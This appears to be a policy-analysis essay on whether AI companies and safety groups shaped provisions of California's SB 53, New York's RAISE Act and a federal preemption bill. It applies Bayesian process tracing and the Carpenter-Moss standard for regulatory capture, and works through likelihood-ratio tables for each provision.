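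That pattern looks like a competitive advantage that comes from familiarity with regulators, the *s* in the formula rather than the *R*. It may not carry over to frontier developers. The 2021 proposal came before legislators reworked the act to cover generative models, so investors were judging rules on high-risk uses of AI.

American evidence is more mixed. William Ciconte, Andrea Rozario and Oktay Urcan studied state and local AI mandates and found that shareholders responded favourably to laws against AI misuse, according to their employer, the Gies College of Business (2025). Shen (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Opportunity, and Regulatory Uncertainty*, measured companies' exposure to AI from their conference calls with analysts and found that uncertainty about regulation raises the return investors demand. A law that settles the rules could therefore lift share prices even if it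 adds costs, and a researcher who saw the rise might wrongly conclude that the law had shielded the companies from competition.

The method is harder to apply to the frontier AI bills. OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies while legislators debated SB 1047, SB 53 and RAISE, so they had no share prices to study. Google and Meta were publicly traded, but they are so large that the cost is too small to detect in their share prices. A permanent expense of $5 million a year, discounted at 10 percent, is worth $50 million today. That is 0.0025 percent of the value of a $2 trillion company, whose shares can move by 1 percent on an ordinary day.

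Investors also anticipate events, so if they think a governor is 80 percent likely to sign a bill, the signing moves prices by only a fifth of the bill's full effect. A bill may also change a dozen times, and each price change reflects the whole text instead of one provision. Fines on banks, the example in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026), suit the method better because each fine has a specific amount and applies to a specific company.

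Other AI news can obscure the market's reaction to a bill. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) used releases by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI as events because they move the shares of companies sensitive to AI. Its results suggest leaving out weeks with a major release, but *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) shows why that may not be enough. Around one AI event on 24 February 2026, unusual trading rose almost as much in the comparison group (0.70 on a logarithmic scale) as in the service companies most exposed to the news (0.73). If an AI bill had reached a vote that week, a researcher could not have told which news investors were trading on.

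## Combining the evidence, provision by provision

Lobbying reports rarely name a clause, text matching can't show who asked for one, and a company can gain from a rule it did nothing to bring about. Such weak evidence can still support a firm judgement when the analyst asks how likely each item would be if the favoured explanation were wrong. Political scientists call this process tracing, in which they use evidence from within a single case, such as the history of one clause, to choose between explanations of how it came about.

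### Tests that an explanation can pass or fail

Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, describes four tests and teaches them with a Sherlock Holmes story about the death of a racehorse trainer.

An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain plausible, but passing proves little. A murder suspect must have been near the scene, for example, but so were other people. For a party's request to explain an amendment, it must have come before the change and concerned the provision that was changed. One letter about California's SB 53 fails this test. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies were writing about the text of 8 July 2025, and the Assembly's privacy committee didn't propose independent audits until its hearing on 16 July. The letter can hardly explain why legislators deleted the audits in August, though a later letter or a meeting could.

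Finding a smoking gun nearly settles the matter. An example would be a company's marked-up copy of SB 53 from August 2025 containing the words that limit reports of stolen model weights to thefts that cause death or injury. Few such documents become public, so failing to find one barely weakens the case against the companies.

A straw-in-the-wind test, such as checking Anthropic's spending on SB 53, slightly shifts the balance of evidence about whose preferences a provision encodes. A doubly decisive test settles the question whichever way it comes out. The complete file of messages to Senator Wiener's staff about one clause would probably provide such a test.

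Illustrative numbers show how the tests differ. The last two columns give the factor by which the odds in favour of the explanation change.

| Test | Chance of the evidence if the explanation is right | Chance if it is wrong | Factor if the evidence turns up | Factor if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
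| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

The factors come from Bayes' rule, which in odds form is:

O(*H* | *E*) = O(*H*) × P(*E* | *H*) / P(*E* | not *H*)

O(*H*) is the odds that explanation *H* is right before the analyst sees evidence *E*, and the fraction is the likelihood ratio. A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. The analyst can convert odds to a probability by dividing them by one plus the odds, so odds of 4 to 1 mean 80 percent.

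Collier warned against applying the four categories rigidly, and in a 2019 addendum recommended Bayesian tools that treat them as matters of degree. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, had already applied such tools to Fairfield's research on how governments tax economic elites, replacing the original study's tests with explicit probabilities. The probabilities remain subjective, but a reader who disagrees can see which one to change.

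The addendum also points out that rival explanations can both be true. This is common with AI bills, where a governor may want a milder law because companies lobbied for one. The odds formula requires a question whose two answers exclude each other, such as whether the change would have happened without the companies' action.

### The odds for one provision

SB 53's whistleblower clause is a good example because one of the people involved has talked about it. Would legislators have narrowed the clause in September 2025 without pressure from AI companies and their trade associations?

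Even odds that the companies were behind the amendment are a reasonable start, since a late change that lightens their duties could come from them or from the governor's lawyers. Testimony by David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who had worked with California legislators, is a reason to start higher. He told a US Senate hearing in 2024 that industry lobbyists made well-intentioned language meaningless "at the 11th hour", but he was describing lobbyists in general, a year before this amendment.

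The main evidence comes from Sunny Gandhi of Encode, a co-sponsor of the bill, who said that companies had pressed Wiener's team about leaks. The companies would probably have commented on the clause anyway, since Wiener had written to several AI companies asking for suggestions, according to the San Francisco Public Press, which cites Politico. But Gandhi attributed the result to the companies' worries rather than the governor's, and a co-sponsor is more likely to do that if the companies' worries were decisive. A 60 percent chance of that explanation if they were decisive and a 20 percent chance if they weren't give a likelihood ratio of 3.

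The amendment also went against the advice of Governor Newsom's expert panel, which had recommended protecting all employees, contractors and third parties. SB 53 was supposed to carry out the panel's report, so a departure from it is less surprising if someone was pushing for one. A likelihood ratio of 2 seems fair, but it shouldn't be much higher because legislators ignored the panel on other points too.

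Some evidence favours the rival explanation, that the clause would have shrunk anyway. In a hearing transcript published by CalMatters, Wiener said he had worked on the late amendments with stakeholders "including the administration". He didn't need more votes, since the privacy committee had passed the bill 10 to 0 when it still protected contractors, but he did need to satisfy Newsom, who had vetoed his previous bill. The governor's involvement is somewhat more likely under the rival explanation, but companies can also lobby governors, so the ratio is about 0.75.

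Finally, the Public Press found letters in a legislative archive in which opponents objected strongly to the early whistleblower provisions. On their own, these might get a ratio of 1.5. But Gandhi has already told us that companies objected, so the letters add little and get perhaps 1.1. Wiener's office refused to say who made the edits, which gets a ratio of 1 because the office would probably have refused in either case.

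| Evidence | Cautious | Central | Generous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandhi's account | 1.5 | 3 | 6 |
| Departure from the panel's advice | 1.2 | 2 | 3 |
| Involvement of the governor's office | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Opponents' letters, given Gandhi's account | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Odds, starting from 1 to 1 | 0.9 | 4.95 | 24.3 |
| Probability that industry pressure caused the change | 47% | 83% | 96% |

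The central estimate is 83 percent, but someone who doubts every piece of evidence ends up slightly below the starting point of 50 percent. Much depends on Gandhi's account, and halving its likelihood ratio alone lowers the estimate to 71 percent. Starting at odds of 1 to 2 instead of 1 to 1 has the same effect.

One document could outweigh all of this evidence. Suppose a researcher found an email in which the governor's lawyers proposed the narrower wording before any company had raised the subject. If that email were 20 times as likely when the change would have happened anyway as when it would not, the probability would fall from 83 percent to 20 percent.

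### Counting the same evidence twice

Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only if each one takes account of the evidence already used. For two items, the correct product is:

P(*E*₁ | *H*) / P(*E*₁ | not *H*) × P(*E*₂ | *H*, *E*₁) / P(*E*₂ | not *H*, *E*₁)

An analyst who gave the opponents' letters a likelihood ratio of 3, ignoring that the companies' objections were already known, would raise the probability from 83 to 93 percent without learning anything new.

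It is easy to count the same evidence twice with AI bills because so many documents share a source. Two newspaper stories may rely on one spokesman. A trade association's letter and a member company's letter may come from the same lobbyist. New York's amended RAISE Act contains California's condition on stolen model weights, but Governor Hochul started from California's text, so the second appearance is not separate evidence that companies wanted the condition.

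### When influence amounts to capture

Showing that companies caused a change doesn't show that they captured the legislature. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, say that capture occurs when an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They ask anyone who alleges capture to do three things:

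- offer a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat
- show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's
- show that the industry acted, with intent, in a way that plausibly caused an appreciable part of the move.

The standard is a response to Stigler's method of inferring a law's purpose from its effects. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's objection that every regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed". They are just as wary of relying on colourful documents. In 1892 the railway lawyer Richard Olney wrote to a railway president advising him not to seek repeal of the law creating the Interstate Commerce Commission, because he expected the commission to adopt the railways' view. Scholars have often quoted the letter as proof of capture, but it proves only that one interested lawyer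 predicted it, and Harris's testimony has the same limit.

Few cases meet the full standard. Carpenter and Moss's best American candidate is the board that used to control which airlines could fly, and even there they found proof of industry action hard to pin down. They accept that they may miss some real capture because they think people diagnose capture far too often.

They also separate strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be without the rule, from weak capture, which makes a rule less useful but still worth having. They distinguish rules that keep out competitors from "corrosive" capture, in which companies weaken rules that cost them money. Rules that keep out competitors resemble moat-building provisions, and corrosive capture resembles burden-reducing ones, though either sort of provision can exist without capture.

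Research on AI policy has mostly catalogued ways in which capture could happen. Before any state had enacted a frontier AI law, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 experts from academia, government and civil society for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* They counted how many experts mentioned each of 15 ways for industry to influence policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, meaning that companies steer which problems get attention. Thirteen mentioned direct advocacy, ten mentioned influence through academics, and nine mentioned companies' control of information. The experts mainly feared that capture would produce weak rules, no rules, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others, whereas the more familiar accusation at the time was that leading companies wanted strict rules to shut out rivals.

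SB 53's later history fits the experts' fear of weak rules better than it fits that accusation. But the interviews show what 17 people believed in 2024, not how often each kind of influence succeeded, and none of the 17 came from the industry itself. Agenda-setting also happens before anyone drafts a clause, so comparing drafts can't detect it.

The main later study, *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026), expanded the list to 27 mechanisms and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. The articles most often justified industry-friendly policy with the claim that regulation stifles innovation. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture. Three quarters of the articles came from Reuters, so the counts partly reflect what one news agency chose to cover. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers in a hurry to regulate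 AI will turn to the dominant companies for expertise. The "technical assistance" that Anthropic gave Wiener's office on SB 53 would raise that concern.

### Verdicts on the five provisions

The table gives six verdicts on five provisions because the revenue test's origin and its later increase need separate verdicts. The percentages are judgements reached by the same method as the worked example, but in fewer steps. Each is the probability that the party in the second column was a necessary cause, except the preemption figure, which concerns only that provision's immediate source.

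| Provision | Likeliest source | Strongest rival | Confidence | Document that would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights reportable only after death or injury (SB 53) | AI companies and trade associations | State officials who wanted fewer reports | 75% | The marked-up draft in which the condition first appeared |
| Revenue test for large developers, first set at $100 million (SB 53) | Anthropic's published framework | Committee staff's own wish to spare start-ups | 80% | Staff drafts from before 7 July 2025 |
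| Increase of that test to $500 million | Opponents speaking for smaller developers | Wiener or Newsom, acting unprompted | 55% | Assembly Appropriations Committee papers for 29 August 2025 |
| Deletion of independent audits (SB 53) | AI companies and trade associations | Doubts that enough auditors existed | 75% | Objections sent between 16 July and 29 August 2025 |
| Narrower whistleblower protection (SB 53) | AI companies and trade associations | The governor's office | 83% | Messages to Wiener's staff, 2–5 September 2025 |
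| Federal preemption (FRONTIER Act) | Republican lawmakers and the White House | AI companies | 85% | Company correspondence with the White House before July 2025 |

Three of the verdicts on SB 53 share one piece of evidence. In September 2025 the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that legislators had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", and listed the audits, the revenue threshold and the limits on reportable incidents among the changes. The committee had added the audits itself, so its staff had reason to find out why they were removed. But staff might also have used that polite phrase for changes the governor wanted. If they did, we should be less confident in all three verdicts.

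### Incident reports only after harm

Part of this provision came from the bill's author and sponsors. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection published the July definition of a critical safety incident, in which two of the four categories already required actual harm. One covered harm from a catastrophic risk, and the other covered a loss of control that caused death, injury or property damage. Only the theft of model weights and deception by a model were reportable without harm.

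The committee then proposed a fifth category, which would have covered the first time a model crossed a danger threshold set by its own developer. The final law omits that category, counts a theft only if it results in death or injury, and no longer counts a loss of control that only damages property. The changes therefore extended an after-harm approach the sponsors had already taken, and critics who attribute all of it to industry go too far.

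Industry pressure is the best explanation for the late changes. The staff's remark about opposition concerns deserves a likelihood ratio of about 3, which raises a 50 percent probability to 75 percent. The Chamber of Commerce coalition's July letter adds little, because its wording fits the amendment poorly. The coalition objected to vague triggers and to having to report incidents at other companies that had modified a developer's model. The amendment's injury requirement does not solve the second problem, since someone could be injured at one of those companies too.

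### The $500 million revenue threshold

The revenue test has the clearest paper trail of the five provisions. Anthropic published its transparency framework on 7 July 2025. Nine days later the privacy committee proposed adding a $100 million revenue test and cited Anthropic's framework for the figure. The dates pass the hoop test, and the citation comes close to being a smoking gun. Staff may have already settled on a number and looked for a source afterwards. They had an independent reason to want a second test, because Newsom's panel had criticised using computing power as the only one, but that would not explain why they chose revenue or $100 million.

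The increase to $500 million is much harder to attribute. The staff recorded it as a response to the opposition, but the Chamber of Commerce coalition had opposed any test based on a developer's size, so a higher threshold did not give it what it asked for. The increase better matches the position of the Chamber of Progress, another trade group, which had complained that the bill would burden start-ups. The cost analysis also supports this attribution, because only smaller developers gained from the higher threshold.

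Neither version is good evidence of capture. Sparing small companies is a respectable public aim, and Wiener told the committee that exempt frontier developers would still have to disclose basic safety information.

### Independent evaluation

The audit requirement and its deletion should be judged separately. The privacy committee gave written reasons for adding the audits, so the requirement's origin is unusually well documented, and confidence that it followed the governor's panel should be above 90 percent.

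Deleting the audits completely fits better with opposition to the duty itself than with concern that the auditing industry was immature, though a reasonable person could have deleted them for that reason. People who commented on the panel's draft in March 2025 had raised this concern, pointing to the lack of standards and evaluators' difficulty getting access to models. But the committee had already dealt with it by delaying the audits until 2030, and anyone worried only about immaturity could have accepted the delay or asked for a longer one. The deletion also went against the panel's advice.

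CSIS reports that New York also removed an evaluation duty from the RAISE Act after fierce opposition. This adds some support, but less than an independent case would, because many of the same companies and associations lobbied on both bills. The verdict applies to 2025. OpenAI has since backed the Illinois law, which requires yearly audits, so not all of the industry opposes such audits in 2026.

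### Whistleblower protection

Of the five provisions, this one comes closest to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard. The panel's recommendation to protect everyone who works on the AI models can serve as the model of the public interest. The final law moved away from that recommendation, and the odds are about five to one that industry pressure was the cause.

Capture is hard to prove here because Carpenter and Moss's definition requires that the industry knowingly push the rule away from the public interest. Gandhi described companies that feared losing trade secrets and companies that feared bad publicity. Protecting trade secrets can benefit the public, but saving a company from embarrassment usually doesn't. Nobody outside the negotiations knows which worry mattered more. Even if this was capture, it was weak capture, because the law still protects some employees who report dangers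 that aren't illegal.

Blaming a particular company is much riskier. If the decisive pressure was equally likely to have come from Anthropic, OpenAI, some other developer or the trade associations, the odds for Anthropic are 1 to 3. Its 2024 request for narrower whistleblower rules might double those odds to 2 to 3, or 40 percent. Multiplying by the 83 percent chance that industry pressure was decisive gives about a one in three chance that Anthropic was responsible.

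### Federal preemption

Representative Obernolte and the White House both wanted to preempt state AI laws before his bill, the Great American AI Act, appeared, so its sponsors did not need a company to suggest the idea. According to CSIS, the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed limiting federal AI money for states with burdensome AI rules. In December 2025, an executive order set up a task force to challenge state laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress to override them.

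The harder question is where the politicians got the idea. Companies had been asking for a national standard in place of state rules since at least early 2025, months before the Action Plan. Lobbying may have shaped the administration's view, or the administration may distrust regulation anyway. Public records can't show which, so the probability that companies were a necessary cause is close to even.

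Carpenter and Moss use preemption as an example of how corrosive capture can work, citing federal bank regulators who blocked state mortgage laws in the 1990s and early 2000s. But they also think deregulation by elected legislators is less likely to count as capture than deregulation by an agency. FRONTIER complicates the comparison because it would impose federal duties, some stricter than the state duties it would displace. Before calling its preemption clause captured, an analyst must show that the whole package would make the public less safe.

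### The safety groups' own preferences

Carpenter and Moss note that activists can also capture regulation if they value something, such as safety, more than the public does and skew the rules to match. The safety groups meet the test of action and intent more clearly than any company does, because three advocacy groups officially sponsored SB 53.

The safety groups were probably also a necessary cause of SB 53's core, the duty to publish a safety plan. SB 1047, which two of the groups had also sponsored, contained a stricter version of that duty before Newsom's panel existed. The best rival explanation is that SB 53 mostly made companies' voluntary commitments binding, to "establish a level playing field", as Senator Scott Wiener's office put it. On that account, companies that kept their promises would have welcomed a rule that bound the others, even without the groups' advocacy. The probability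 that the groups were necessary seems to be about 65 percent.

It is much less clear that they moved policy away from the public interest. They can point to the governor's panel, which recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. But agreement among experts is only partly independent evidence, because the same people often contribute to several policy efforts. CSIS notes that Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, co-wrote the panel's report and helped lead the drafting of the European Union's code of practice. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then led another part of the same code. Some civil society groups active in both California and the European Union had the same philanthropic funders.

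A better case against the safety groups concerns which dangers lawmakers chose to regulate. In one survey that Birhane and colleagues cite, 68 percent of respondents named privacy and civil rights violations among their concerns about AI, but California's frontier bills deal almost entirely with catastrophes. Some experts whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had feared such an imbalance. To show capture, though, a critic would need evidence that the frontier bills displaced other bills. In 2025 the same legislature was also considering three bills on auditing AI in other settings (AB 1018, SB 420 and AB 1405), so lawmakers had not dropped the subject.

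The groups also conceded a good deal, as Gandhi's defence of the narrower whistleblower clause showed. The Public Press reports that AI firms directly fund some of the safety organisations that urge caution about mandatory transparency. A researcher should therefore check each group's funding before treating its approval of a compromise as independent of the industry.

Two sets of documents would settle most of these questions: the drafts the sponsors gave Wiener before he introduced each bill, and the grant proposals in which the groups told their funders what legislation they hoped to pass.
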